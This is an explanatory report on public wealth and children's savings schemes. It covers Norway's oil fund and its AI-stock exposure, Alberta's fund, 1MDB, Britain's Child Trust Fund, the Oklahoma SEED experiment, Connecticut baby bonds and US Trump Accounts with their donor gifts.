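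Stoltenberg's side can reasonably reply that Parliament wrote the policy and can openly change it, and that a fund forced to sell the largest technology companies would no longer track the market. According to remarks by Bache reported in Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, the underlying problem is that some choices that strengthen confidence in the fund at home may weaken its position abroad.

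### How AI shares affected the fund

Nvidia was the fund's largest holding at the end of June 2026, followed by Microsoft and Apple, according to Fortune. The fund's benchmark follows the world market, and these companies had become a large part of it, so the managers did not need to make a special bet on AI to arrive at these holdings.

AI-related shares helped the fund achieve a record result in the first half of the year. It returned 9.4% overall and 13.0% on its shares. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year*, chief executive Nicolai Tangen gave particular credit to Asian technology stocks. The fund returned 11.5% in the second quarter, and its shares 16%, according to Fortune. That implies the fund lost about 2% in the first quarter. South Korea's main share index, which includes the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, peaked eleven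 days before the half-year ended.

The fund lost 0.5% in the third quarter. Shares returned 0.5%, but bonds lost 3.5%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026). Energy stocks rose the most.

For every 1% of the fund that was in Nvidia, the autumn slump in the company's shares cost about 105 billion kroner, nearly a fifth of what the government spends from the fund in a year.

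Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund, lists four disaster scenarios in *First half 2026* (2026), one of them an "AI correction", with estimated losses of between 20% and 37% of the fund. Spending of 616 billion kroner, the amount in the 2027 budget deal, would be 3.4% of the fund after a 20% fall and 4.3% after a 37% fall. The state would then have to cut spending, raise taxes or spend several years withdrawing more than the guideline allows. A government-appointed expert panel had earlier warned that returns may fall while pressure to withdraw money grows.

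The fund has also missed some of the gains from AI. Its mandate keeps it out of private equity, so, unlike the Danish pension company PKA, it could not invest in an AI developer years before a stock market listing.

### Alberta stopped saving

The Canadian province of Alberta created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska's fund and two decades before Norway's first deposit. The province started it with C$1.5 billion and 30% of its yearly income from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources.

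Alberta's government soon needed the money for other things, and from 1982 it moved the fund's investment income into the general budget. It then halved the deposit rate to 15%, and in 1987, after oil prices had collapsed, it stopped regular deposits. The fund was worth about C$12.7 billion that year. In 2025 it was worth roughly C$30 billion, or some C$6,000 per resident. After inflation, that total is about the same as in 1987.

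Alberta's fund has contributed more than C$40 billion to the provincial budget, and Albertans pay low income taxes and no provincial sales tax. But people who lived there in the 1980s and 1990s received most of the benefit, and later residents inherited little. Alberta could not have matched Norway's fund by saving alone, because Norway also taxes oil companies more heavily and owns more of the industry.

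Alberta had no lasting deposit rule like the one in Alaska's constitution, and no payout rule that left enough income in the fund to keep up with inflation. A simple majority in the legislature could change how much was deposited and paid out, and did. Norway's rules are almost as easy to change on paper, but several governments, from both left and right, have kept to them. Norway also had the advantage of starting with a budget strong enough to save most of its oil income.

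### 1MDB and the missing separation of powers

Malaysia's government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009 to invest for the country's development. It had no oil surplus to save and raised most of its money by borrowing. Prime Minister Najib Razak was also finance minister and chaired its board of advisers. The company's rules required his written approval for major decisions.

The theft began within months. 1MDB agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with a private oil company, PetroSaudi, and $700 million of it went to a company controlled by Jho Low, a financier close to Najib's family. In 2012 and 2013 Goldman Sachs helped 1MDB raise $6.5 billion from bonds, and people connected to the fund took much of that too. The US Department of Justice estimates that they stole more than $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015. About $681 million went into Najib's personal bank accounts.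 He lost power in the 2018 election and later went to prison, but the Malaysian state still had to repay the debts.

1MDB had a board, auditors and official-looking accounts, though it changed auditors twice and filed accounts late. It did not separate the politician who owned the fund on the public's behalf from the people who moved the money. In Norway, the finance minister cannot approve individual investments. Limits on what 1MDB could buy would also have helped, because outsiders can check the price of a listed share but have to trust someone's valuation of a private joint venture. Nobody could look up 1MDB's holdings, so journalists had to piece the story together from leaked documents.

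### What Norwegians gain and lose without a dividend

A fund that pays for public services can benefit people without requiring them to apply, including newborns, recent immigrants and people too ill to deal with paperwork, whereas Alaskans have to apply for their dividend every year. Services can also go to those who need them most. A sick person gets more from a hospital than from an equal share of its budget, and a worker who loses a job in Norway receives unemployment benefit of about 62% of previous pay. No Norwegian has a personal claim on the fund, so residents cannot sue for a share, and parliament can move the money from one need to another.

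The effect on inequality is harder to measure. Norway already had small income gaps and a large welfare state before the fund's first deposit, so the fund did not create them. Part of the benefit also comes as lower taxes. Well-off Norwegians gain a lot if the state would otherwise have raised income tax, which takes more from high earners, while poorer households gain more if it would have cut home care or child benefit.

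The obvious drawback is that no one can see their own part of the fund. A Norwegian family can't tell which lessons or operations oil money paid for, and can't choose to spend its share on a deposit for a flat. Citizens also have little direct influence over the fund. In 2025 seven civil society organisations gathered 56 people from around the country to discuss how Norway should use its wealth, according to the Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future. The participants wanted part of the fund to go into riskier investments that help developing countries, as bbc.bm reported, but only the organisers had promised to accept their advice.

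Parliament could stop following the guideline without taking a payment away from anyone, which Alaska's politicians could not do. Hammond's argument for the dividend therefore implies that Norway's fund would be less well defended. Yet the fund has had broad support for thirty years, perhaps because so much of the budget now depends on it. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) describes the Norwegian welfare state as completely dependent on the fund's returns. This dependence gives nearly every voter a reason to protect the fund, but also to want high returns, even from companies that the old ethical guidelines would have excluded.

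The arrangement depends on people trusting the state to spend the money well, and Norwegians trust their government more than people in most rich countries do. A Russian in 1992 who had just lost a lifetime's savings to inflation would have had good reason to prefer even a voucher worth a few dollars to a state fund.

Norway's fund also covers a large share of the state budget, about 27%. In the United States, a $1 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year would cover less than 1% of federal spending. Few Americans would notice the difference in their services, or notice if Congress stopped the transfers.

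## Accounts opened for children: Britain, Oklahoma and Connecticut

The owner of an endowed account can look up its value, which no Norwegian can do with a share of the Oil Fund. Opening the account at birth also avoids two problems of the share schemes in Britain and Russia, because a baby needs no savings to take part and cannot sell early. Britain opened accounts for 6.3 million children. Researchers in Oklahoma tested the idea in a randomised experiment, and Connecticut has invested money for babies from poorer families since 2023.

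### How Britain opened the accounts

Tony Blair's Labour government launched the Child Trust Fund in 2005 for children born from September 2002 onwards. The government wanted every child to start adult life with some money and hoped the accounts would get families into the habit of saving.

Families did not have to apply for an account. When a family claimed Child Benefit, a payment that went to almost all parents, the tax authority HMRC posted them a voucher. They had a year to take it to a bank, building society or other approved provider. If they did nothing, HMRC opened an account for the child. Most children received about £250, and children in care or from low-income families received about £500. Some also got a second payment at age seven. Relatives could add money, and the child could withdraw the balance at 18 and spend it on anything.

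HMRC had to open 1.7 million Child Trust Fund accounts itself, 28% of the total, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). Just over half of these accounts belonged to children from low-income families, who held only 36% of all accounts. This means about 40% of low-income parents let the voucher for opening an account lapse, compared with about 21% of other parents. A scheme that relied on parents to act would have missed about twice as large a share of poorer children as of other children.

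Poorer children also received less from family and friends. In the 2011–12 tax year, 11% of low-income children's accounts received such payments, averaging £202, compared with 27% of other children's accounts, averaging £342. Averaged over all accounts in each group, that is about £22 for each low-income child and £92 for each of the others. If that £70 gap had lasted, it would have outweighed the extra £250 the state gave low-income children in less than four years. The accounts are also tax-free, with a contribution limit now set at £9,000 a year, so the families able to put in the most gained the most from the tax break.

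In 2011, evaluators checked whether the scheme had made families save more, counting money in other accounts. They found a significant increase for children whose parents did not own their home, but no significant effect across all children. Better-off parents may have moved money into the scheme that they would have saved anyway.

### An easy scheme to close

Labour lost power in May 2010, when the government was borrowing about a tenth of national income. The new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats cut the payments that August and stopped them the following January, saving roughly half a billion pounds a year. Children born after January 2, 2011 did not get accounts.

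Britain's coalition government left existing accounts alone, and later governments have too. Holding the accounts in the children's own names protected money the state had already paid in, but it did not protect children born later, who had no vote and no account to lose. By contrast, Alaska's 2016 dividend cut cost almost every voter money.

The Junior ISA, which replaced the Child Trust Fund, offers the same tax break with no state money and no automatic enrolment. About 1.37 million Junior ISAs received a payment in 2023–24, averaging £1,347, according to HMRC's *Commentary for Annual savings statistics* (2025). That is roughly one account for every ten children in Britain.

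### Finding the owners at eighteen

The first owners turned 18 in September 2020. HMRC had enrolled them without asking, but they now had to find the provider, prove their identity and decide what to do with the money. Many have not done so.

| Position in April | Accounts matured so far | Still unclaimed | Unclaimed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 320,000 | 145,000 | 45% |
| 2022 | 766,000 | 428,000 | 56% |
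| 2025 | 3,043,000 | 758,000 | 25% |
| 2026 | 3,784,000 | 827,000 | 22% |

The 2022 figures come from a UK government reply to a committee of MPs, and the 2026 figures from HMRC statistics summarised in *How to find a Child Trust Fund* (Yurday, 2026). In April 2026 the unclaimed accounts held an average of £2,310 each, or about £1.9 billion in total. The unclaimed share has fallen because many people claim a year or more late, but the number of unclaimed accounts is still rising as more accounts mature. The last accounts will mature in 2029.

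These figures are an imperfect count of people who have lost track of their money. HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people* (2026) notes that some owners know about their account and have chosen to leave it invested. But HMRC counts an account as dealt with if the provider has automatically moved it into an adult savings account, and some of those owners may not know about it either.

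No official figures show who the missing owners are. The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told parliament that HMRC does not receive a breakdown of the unclaimed accounts (Rigby, 2025, *Child Trust Fund*). MoneyWeek's *Child Trust Funds* reports that a committee of MPs concluded that many of the owners come from low-income backgrounds, and indirect evidence supports this. Accounts that matured and left the scheme in 2024–25 were worth £3,203 on average, while those still unclaimed in April 2025 were worth £1,980. At 6% a year after charges, £250 grows to about £710 over 18 years and £500 to about £1,430. An account worth more than £3,000 therefore probably had family money in it, and a family that pays in is unlikely to forget the account. Parents who never used the voucher never chose a provider, so they have less information about the account to pass on to their child. In a 2019 survey, one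 in six parents of children in the eligible age groups said they had not heard of the scheme.

Automatic enrolment reached the poorest children at birth, but they had to claim the money 18 years later, and some did not. That ought to be easier to fix than a lack of savings, since the problem is contacting them. HMRC mentions the accounts when it sends 15-year-olds their National Insurance number, and it writes to 21-year-olds who have not claimed. It also runs a free tracing service, but the Financial Conduct Authority warned in September 2026 that firms advertising on social media had charged people as much as £400 to find an account, about a sixth of the average account's value. The Treasury set up a taskforce with the providers in June.

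Children in care often had nobody to pay into their Child Trust Funds or keep the paperwork. Their accounts were worth £1,101 on average in April 2021, compared with £1,911 for all accounts. A charity, The Share Foundation, manages accounts for those without a responsible adult. The designers also made no provision for the estimated 63,000 to 126,000 account owners who lack the mental capacity to handle money. Their parents have had to apply to a court for permission to withdraw a sum that may be too small to justify the effort. In November 2026 ministers promised a law that would let families go straight to the provider, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Child Trust Fund injustice to end under Government plans* (2026).

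The providers have less reason than the owners to hurry. The National Audit Office estimated that they could be earning up to £100 million a year in charges, which is about 1% of what the accounts were worth in 2021 and many times the rate that Norway's fund pays. A 1% annual charge takes about a sixth of the final sum over 18 years, and owners who don't know their accounts exist won't move them to a cheaper provider. This is a mild form of capture, in which companies profit from the owners' inattention.

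### The Oklahoma experiment

Britain gave accounts to everyone at once, so nobody can say for certain how the same children would have fared without them. SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK) was designed to measure the difference accounts make. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis drew babies at random from Oklahoma's 2007 birth records and interviewed their mothers. The mothers of roughly 2,700 children agreed to take part, and the researchers then randomly assigned about half of these children to a treatment group. Random assignment should make groups of that size similar in income, race and education, so later differences between them probably come from the accounts.

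Each of the 1,358 children in the treatment group got $1,000 in a 529 account, a US college savings account. The federal government now pays the same amount into Trump Accounts for newborns. Oklahoma owned the account on the child's behalf, so the money did not count toward the savings limits for families receiving food assistance. Parents could opt out but did not have to sign anything. Unlike a British 18-year-old, the child cannot withdraw the money as cash, because the state sends it straight to a college or training provider.

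The researchers also encouraged treatment families to open a second account of their own, with a temporary $100 bonus and, for lower-income families, matching money for whatever they saved. Together with the control group, this let them compare three ways of getting people into the same savings plan:

| How families were asked | Children with an account by about age seven |
|---|---|
| Automatic account with a right to opt out | almost all |
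| Invitation to open one's own account, with a $100 bonus | about one in six |
| No invitation or bonus | about 3% |

Automatic opening therefore achieved far more than either a cash bonus or a good savings plan alone. *Socioeconomic Status and Early Savings Outcomes*, by Beverly, Kim and colleagues, found that better-off families were more likely to respond to the invitation. Automatic accounts removed that difference. According to the Brown School's *New Research*, they raised the share of low-income children with money in one of these accounts by 99 percentage points, so almost none of those children would have had any otherwise.

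Clancy, Beverly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Financial Facts* that the $1,000 had grown to about $2,300 by the end of 2021, when the children were about 14. That is a return of about 6% a year, or 4% after inflation, even though the deposit was made just before the 2008 crash. But $2,300 was only about a fifth of one year's average tuition at a public university in the student's home state.

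Treatment children had more than three times as much in the college savings plan as control children. Much of the difference came from the free deposit and its growth, since most treatment families never put in their own money. The Oklahoma researchers found that parents saved more in the plan, on average, when the child already had an account, but they measured only one type of account. The British evaluators, who looked at all of a child's savings, found no overall increase, so some Oklahoma parents may have moved money they were already putting aside.

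### Hope, maths and mothers' moods

Supporters of children's accounts often claim that owning even a small sum changes how a family thinks about the future. The evidence from Oklahoma weakly supports this.

In the early years, mothers in the treatment group reported fewer symptoms of depression and higher hopes for their child's education, and the children did better on a measure of social and emotional development. The effects were small, though *Universal accounts at birth* (Beverly, Clancy and Sherraden, 2016) reports that they were often larger for disadvantaged children. More recently, treatment children were more hopeful, thought better of themselves as students and had stronger maths skills, according to the Mott Foundation's *Seeding the future*.

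The researchers think $1,000 that nobody can touch for 18 years could improve a four-year-old's behaviour by affecting the parents, who may feel more optimistic and treat the child as a future student. That is plausible, and random assignment rules out the simplest objection, that hopeful parents are the ones who open accounts. However, the team measured many outcomes over the years, and some will differ between two groups by chance. Most of the psychological measures also depend on what mothers and children said about themselves, and the mothers knew about the money.

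The people who ran and paid for the study also hoped it would succeed. Michael Sherraden, who leads the team, devised the policy it tests, and the Mott Foundation has funded the research from the start. This is not enough to dismiss the results, but it is a reason to wait for outcomes that are harder to influence, such as whether the children, who turned 18 in 2025, enrol in and finish college.

### Connecticut's baby bonds

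In 2021, Connecticut became the first US state to pass a law creating baby bonds. A baby bond is public money that the state invests when a child is born, for the child to use as an adult, usually with more for poorer children. Despite the name, the child does not own a bond.

A baby qualifies if HUSKY, Connecticut's version of the public health insurance programme Medicaid, covered the birth. In 2025, a family of four could get HUSKY for its children with an income of up to $64,622, or up to $84,555 if one member was pregnant, according to CT Mirror (2025). The state already knows which births it has paid for, so parents do not need to apply. Before the state introduced the accounts, HUSKY covered about 16,000 births a year, nearly half of all births in Connecticut, Connecticut Public (2021) reported.

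The state sets aside $3,200 for each child, which the treasurer holds and invests together with the other children's money. The child has a claim on a pool that the state controls, a weaker right than a British child's ownership of an account at a bank. Between the ages of 18 and 30, participants can claim the money to buy a home in Connecticut, start or invest in a business there, pay for education or job training, or save for retirement. They must still live in the state and have completed a basic personal finance course, according to the State of Connecticut's *Sample Participant Letter*.

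The programme nearly failed before the state deposited any money. Governor Ned Lamont's office opposed the original plan to borrow the funds, according to Connecticut Public's *State Treasurer Eric Russell touts baby bonds program in New Haven* (2023). The law took effect in July 2021, but the state made no deposits for two years. In May 2023 the governor, legislators and the new treasurer, Erick Russell, agreed to use $381 million that the state had set aside in 2019 as a guarantee connected with its teachers' pension fund. The state replaced the guarantee with a cheap insurance policy and moved the cash into a trust for the baby bonds.

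Because of the delay, only babies born on or after July 1, 2023 qualify. At 16,000 births a year, that excludes about 32,000 children who would have been eligible under the original law.

The trust is meant to cover 12 years of births. Sixteen thousand deposits of $3,200 cost about $51 million a year, or $614 million over 12 years, so the $381 million will be enough only if it earns good returns before it is spent or if births fall. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* promise "up to" $3,200 per child, so the state could deposit less. Paying in advance has one clear advantage over the British scheme, because no government has to find the money again in each year's budget. But the legislature has already moved a reserve away from teachers' pensions, so it could presumably move this one too.

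Connecticut expects each $3,200 to grow to between $10,000 and $24,000, depending on when the owner claims it. Those figures imply a return of 6.5% to 7% a year and do not allow for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, the payouts would be worth about $6,400 at 18 and $11,400 at 30 in today's money. The larger sum would just cover the minimum deposit of 3.5% on a $325,000 home bought with a federally insured mortgage. It would help someone with a steady job who can get a mortgage much more than someone who can't.

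No one can claim the Connecticut money until 2041, so it is not yet known how many people will. Connecticut has made claiming harder than Britain did, with a list of permitted uses, a required course and a residence rule. Someone who grows up in Hartford and moves to Massachusetts for work will have to move back before turning 31 or lose the money. The rules keep the spending in the state, which helped win politicians' support. They will probably also increase the number of people who never collect, including some who need the help and left the state to find work.

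### How large a deposit would narrow the racial wealth gap

The best-known American case for baby bonds is that they would narrow the wealth gap between Black and white families. The economist Naomi Zewde estimated this effect in *Universal Baby Bonds Reduce Black-White Wealth Inequality* (2020), using a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968. The survey records what young adults own and what their parents owned when they were born, so Zewde could calculate the bond each would have received and add its value to their wealth. Babies from the poorest families would have received $50,000, with smaller bonds for those from wealthier families.

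Without the bonds, the median white young adult had about $46,000 and the median Black young adult about $2,900, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. With them, the figures were about $79,000 and $58,000, or 1.4 to 1. The dollar gap fell proportionally less, from about $43,000 to $21,000, because many white families also have little wealth and their children would receive large bonds too.

Connecticut's programme is much smaller. If the median Black young adult in Zewde's data received its $6,400, in today's money, and the median white one got nothing, the ratio between their wealth would drop from nearly 16 to about 5, but the dollar gap would only shrink from $43,000 to about $37,000. When people start with almost nothing, a small deposit can greatly reduce the ratio and still leave them unable to afford what wealthier people buy.

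Zewde's simulation also depends on assumptions that favour the bonds, mainly that every recipient still has the whole sum. Some would spend it on a car, a parent's rent or a medical bill, which might be sensible but would remove it from their measured wealth. *Would Baby Bonds Reduce Racial Retirement Wealth Inequality?* (2023) raises the same point about later life. The effect there is uncertain, and inequality could grow if poorer recipients have to use the money for immediate needs. The simulation also holds everything else constant, including how much families save for their children and who pays the extra tax. With about 3.6 million births a year in the United States, an average bond of $20,000 would cost $72 billion a year.

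The result also depends on the choice of the median. The median is a reasonable measure because it describes a typical person, but comparing average wealth would show much less progress, because a small number of very rich families, most of them white, hold a large part of all wealth. No bond of this size would change that.

### Choosing whom to include

The three schemes differed in how they treated poor and rich children. Oklahoma gave every child in the treatment group the same $1,000, though it later added a second deposit that was larger for poorer children. Britain gave every child a deposit and poorer children twice as much. Connecticut gives money only to children whose births Medicaid covered, which allows a larger deposit. If the state spread the same $51 million a year over all of its roughly 35,000 annual births, each child would get about $1,460 instead of $3,200.

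An income cut-off at birth is crude, though. A baby whose family earns slightly too much gets nothing, and so does one whose parents lose their jobs a month after the birth. Income is also a poor guide to wealth. Two families on $60,000 a year may differ greatly in wealth if one owns a house and expects to inherit another, and white families in the United States usually own far more than Black families with the same income. The bonds in Zewde's simulation therefore depend on net worth, as the Center on Poverty and Social Policy's *"Baby bonds" would dramatically reduce racial wealth inequality* explains.

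No American government agency keeps a record of what each family owns. To pay bonds according to net worth, the state would have to ask parents to declare their savings, debts and home value, probably within months of a birth. Experience in Britain and Oklahoma suggests that many parents would not return the form, and that the poorest would be the least likely to. Designers may therefore have to accept a rougher measure, such as Medicaid coverage, which lets the state include children without asking their parents for anything.

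## Trump Accounts in the United States

Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children that Congress created in July 2025 in President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. By October 2026 nearly 70 million children had one, about eleven times as many as Britain's Child Trust Fund ever covered. Like the Oklahoma researchers, the Treasury opened most of the accounts without asking parents. But a parent has to ask for the $1,000 the government offers newborns, and about three quarters of eligible children had not received it by early December.

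### The rules

Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account, according to the IRS's first guidance on the law, *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025). Only US citizens born from January 1, 2025 to December 31, 2028 can get the $1,000 seed deposit. The government pays it even to families who owe no income tax, and cannot withhold it to recover parents' debts such as unpaid taxes or child support.

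Family, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year. An employer can give up to $2,500 a year per employee, and the employee pays no tax on it. Both limits will rise with inflation after 2027. Neither the seed deposit nor gifts from governments or charities count towards the $5,000.

The money must go into a fund that tracks the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American companies. The fund cannot borrow to invest or charge more than 0.1% a year. Parents can't choose a fund that specialises in AI, but the index includes the big AI companies. Over 18 years, a 0.1% annual charge reduces the final sum by less than 2%, compared with almost a quarter at 1.5%, the maximum charge on the standard type of Child Trust Fund in Britain.

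Nobody can withdraw money until January 1 of the year the child turns 18, so a child born in October 2025 gets access in January 2043, at 17. The account then becomes an ordinary individual retirement account. The owner can spend the money on anything. They pay income tax on most of it, plus a 10% penalty if they withdraw it before age 59½. The penalty does not apply to some uses, including higher education, up to $10,000 towards a first home, and up to $5,000 after the birth of a child.

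The tax benefit for families who add their own savings is modest. They get no deduction for contributions, but the growth isn't taxed until it is withdrawn. Their contributions then come out tax-free, while the growth, the seed, and any money from employers or charities count as income. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026) estimates that, with a 7% return and a 20% tax rate, $2,500 of a parent's money grows to about $8,450 in 18 years and leaves about $7,260 after tax. In a 529 college savings account, an owner who spends the money on education keeps the full $8,450. In an ordinary account whose returns are taxed every year, about $6,670 remains.

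Ordinary accounts can leave families with more money after tax than Trump Accounts, because long-term gains are taxed at a lower rate than Trump Account withdrawals. Families saving for college therefore have little tax reason to use a Trump Account unless an employer or donor is also contributing.

### What $1,000 grows to

At a return of 6% a year, with contributions at the start of each year, the account is worth:

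value at 18 = 1,000 × 1.06¹⁸ + yearly contribution × (1.06 + 1.06² + … + 1.06¹⁸)

The first part comes to $2,854. The sum in brackets is 32.76, so each dollar that a family adds every year becomes about $33.

| Paid in | Family's own money | Value after 18 years | In today's prices, with 2.5% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 seed only | $0 | $2,854 | about $1,830 |
| Seed plus $100 a year | $1,800 | $6,130 | about $3,930 |
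| Seed plus $5,000 a year | $90,000 | $166,654 | about $107,000 |

The brokerage firm Charles Schwab estimated a higher maximum, about $191,000 at the same return, because it raised the yearly contribution with inflation.

Trump said that if all goes well the children will "end up being quite rich by the time they're 18", according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). That could be true for children in the bottom row, whose parents contribute $5,000 a year. A child with only the seed would have $2,854. An owner in the 12% tax bracket who withdrew it all to buy a used car would keep about $2,230 after tax.

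### Sign-ups before and after the launch

Parents could sign up by filing a form with their 2025 tax return. By mid-June 2026, they had signed up more than 6 million of the country's 73 million children (Almazora, 2026, *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups*). The accounts began accepting money on July 4, and signups reached 7 million by the end of the month (Bramwell, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). By the end of September, the total was between 8 million and 10 million.

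The June total included about 1.4 million children who qualified for the seed. Almazora reported this as 39% of those eligible, but that percentage seems to be based on only one year's births, about 3.6 million. By June, eligible babies had been born for almost a year and a half, so the true share was nearer 27%.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that 86% of the accounts belonged to families earning less than $200,000 a year. Almazora compared this with census data showing that about 95% of households with children earn less than that. If both figures are right, families earning more than $200,000 were about three times as likely to sign up as other families.

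The 95% looks too high, though, because more than a tenth of all American households earn over $200,000, and households with children are unlikely to be much poorer than the others. The gap may be small or may not exist. In any case, the 86% doesn't show whether poor families signed up, because a $200,000 cutoff puts a family earning $20,000 in the same group as one earning $190,000.

### Sixty million automatic accounts

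The Treasury originally ruled out opening accounts for everyone, partly because it could not share tax return information with the firms that run the accounts. It changed course after concluding that voluntary sign-up would level off at around 50% of children. It cited the precedent of Maine's college grants for newborns, which had reached only about 40% when parents had to apply.

*Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026) describes a single trust that invests the children's money. Each child has a separate account, but the trust pools the money so that the trustee can trade without handling any child's tax data. The Treasury acts for the child until a parent or guardian claims the account. *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Treasury announced on October 1 that it had enrolled more than 60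 million children this way. The Treasury expects to add about 2 million children from each future birth year.

Governments and charities can give money to an unclaimed account, but relatives and employers cannot pay in until a parent claims it by installing an app or visiting a website, proving their identity and their relationship to the child, and accepting the terms. The $1,000 seed for newborns also requires the parent to make a formal request, known as an election, and the Treasury concluded that it could not make one on a family's behalf. In the notice announcing automatic enrolment, the Treasury argued that children should not miss out "merely because no adult completed an election", but newborns can still lose the seed for that reason.

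By early December about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000 seed deposit, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026). The share was about the same in June, so automatic enrolment seems to have made almost no difference. Some of the remaining parents have newborns and have not got round to claiming the money. But about 5 million children are still without it, and the Treasury does not invest it in the meantime. At 6% a year, a deposit made when a child is five grows to about $2,130 by age 18, compared with $2,854 for one made at birth.

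### How many families have claimed

Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the automatic accounts in the first week, according to *60 million children got Trump Accounts* (Paudel, 2026). Claims then rose sharply around Thanksgiving, to nearly a million in five days.

The administration's headline figures do not include a total for claimed accounts. If every child whose parents signed up before October counts as claimed, the total is probably 10 million to 12 million, or about one account in six. The true proportion may be lower, because by late November adults had claimed accounts for fewer than one in ten of the children eligible for the largest cash gift.

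*Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (Primack, 2026) gives three reasons why parents hold back from claiming the accounts. Many have not heard of them, and the Treasury appears to have bought no advertising. Claiming one requires a lot of clicks, photographs and sensitive information. And most Americans dislike the president whose name is on the accounts.

A September survey by the nonprofit Commonwealth supports the first explanation. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), 55% of eligible parents knew about the accounts and 5% had opened one. Even among parents whose children qualified for the government's $1,000 seed deposit, only 65% knew about the accounts. Another 38% of all the parents surveyed said they intended to open one. Claims should rise in early 2027, when most of the big tax-filing services will offer to file them with a family's tax return.

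### The Dell gift

Donors who want to give to many children at once pay the Treasury, which divides the gift equally among a defined group. The group can be all account holders under 18, those born in certain years, or those in an area with at least 5,000 account holders. Donors cannot select children by family income.

Michael Dell, founder of the computer company, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 for each of 25 million children. The money is for children aged ten and under who were born too early for the federal seed deposit and live in ZIP codes where the median income is below $150,000. The income limit excludes few areas besides the richest, since 25 million is around 70% of children in that age group. A five-year-old's $250 would grow to about $530 by age 18 at 6% a year.

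The accounts held more than $9 billion in late November, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). The Dells gave about $6.25 billion of that, or over two thirds. Federal seed deposits made up about $1.7 billion, and family and friends contributed just over $1 billion. The money is spread over some 27 million accounts, and the other 40 million or more are empty.

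### SpaceX shares for children

In September 2026 the Treasury made an exception to the rule that accounts can hold only index funds, allowing charities and governments to donate shares in individual listed American companies. The child's account must keep the shares for five years or until the year the child turns 18, whichever comes first.

Executives at SpaceX, the rocket company that also invests heavily in AI, have made the biggest pledges under this rule. Gwynne Shotwell, its president, and her husband promised to give one of their own shares to each of more than 2 million children, starting in December with 11- to 17-year-olds in lower-income areas. At the November 25 closing price of $127.44, those shares would be worth about $255 million.

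SpaceX itself pledged that day to give one newly issued share to "every currently active Trump Account" (SpaceX, 2026). Elon Musk, its chief executive, will match it with one of his own shares, but not until June 2027, when he will be free to transfer his stock. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) puts the combined value of the two gifts at nearly $18 billion, or $255 per child, if all 70 million accounts qualified.

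SpaceX would receive no money for the new shares, so its existing shareholders would pay for them through dilution. The company has about 13.58 billion shares, and issuing 70 million more would reduce each existing holder's stake by about 0.5%. Someone with 1,000 shares would lose about $650. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he would bear that share of the cost of SpaceX's gift, as well as the full cost of his own gift. Other shareholders, including pension funds, would together lose about $4.9 billion.

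The 140 million donated shares would give the children about 1% of SpaceX in total but only about 0.2% of the votes, because each donated share carries one vote and each share in the founders' class carries ten. Musk controls 82% of the votes.

SpaceX has not said whether "active" accounts include those that nobody has claimed. If only the roughly 11 million claimed accounts qualified, the two gifts together would be worth $2.8 billion, not $18 billion, and would miss the children whose parents have not heard of the accounts. But the Treasury's rules for large gifts require equal shares for everyone in the group, which seems to include holders of unclaimed accounts. The pledge also needs approval from the government and others.

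The gift would leave some children with badly unbalanced portfolios. A nine-year-old with the Dells' $250 and two SpaceX shares would have half of the account in one company and could not sell those shares for five years. If they fell as far as Nvidia's did that autumn, the child would lose about $120 of the $505. A family that got the shares for free may not mind, but $255 in an index fund would have given the child a stake in hundreds of companies, including many that stand to gain from AI.

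### A small stake for children who would have none

Even $1,000 would be a large change for the poorest half of American households, which own about 1% of shares and mutual funds. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) calls the programme one of the fastest-growing of its kind in American history, a claim that is hard to dispute if measured by accounts opened. The $1,000 seed would cost about $3.6 billion a year if every eligible family claimed it, while the larger baby bonds that would narrow racial wealth gaps would cost around $72 billion.

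The accounts could prove more valuable as a way of delivering money than for the $1,000 itself. A future government that wanted to give children a stake in AI companies would already have an account for nearly every child, and it could use them without waiting for parents, because even an unclaimed account can receive government money. Congress could probably solve the problem of the unclaimed seed the same way, by paying $1,000 to everyone born in a given year as a general gift, although some recipients would not be citizens. Brad Gerstner, the investor who campaigned for the accounts, hopes AI companies will contribute stakes voluntarily.

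### Who adds money

Critics mainly object that, after the seed deposit, the accounts reward families who can save. In June, Madeline Brown of the Urban Institute, a Washington research group, asked whether low-income families were among those who had signed up or the larger group that had not. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, which favours small government, predicted that the families best able to navigate the system would be its main users. Automatic enrolment addressed part of their objection, but parents still have to act before anyone in the family can pay in.

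Families put nearly $125 million into Trump Accounts in the first five days, and 60% of contributions were below $100, according to *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days* (Datoc, 2026). By late November, more than 3 million relatives and friends had given over $1 billion, an average of about $330 each. If 60% of contributions were still below $100 and each person gave once, those contributions made up at most 18% of the money, and the other 40% of contributors gave at least 82%. Without a breakdown by family income, we can't tell how many of the large contributions came from rich families, but few poor families have $1,000 to put away until a child turns 18.

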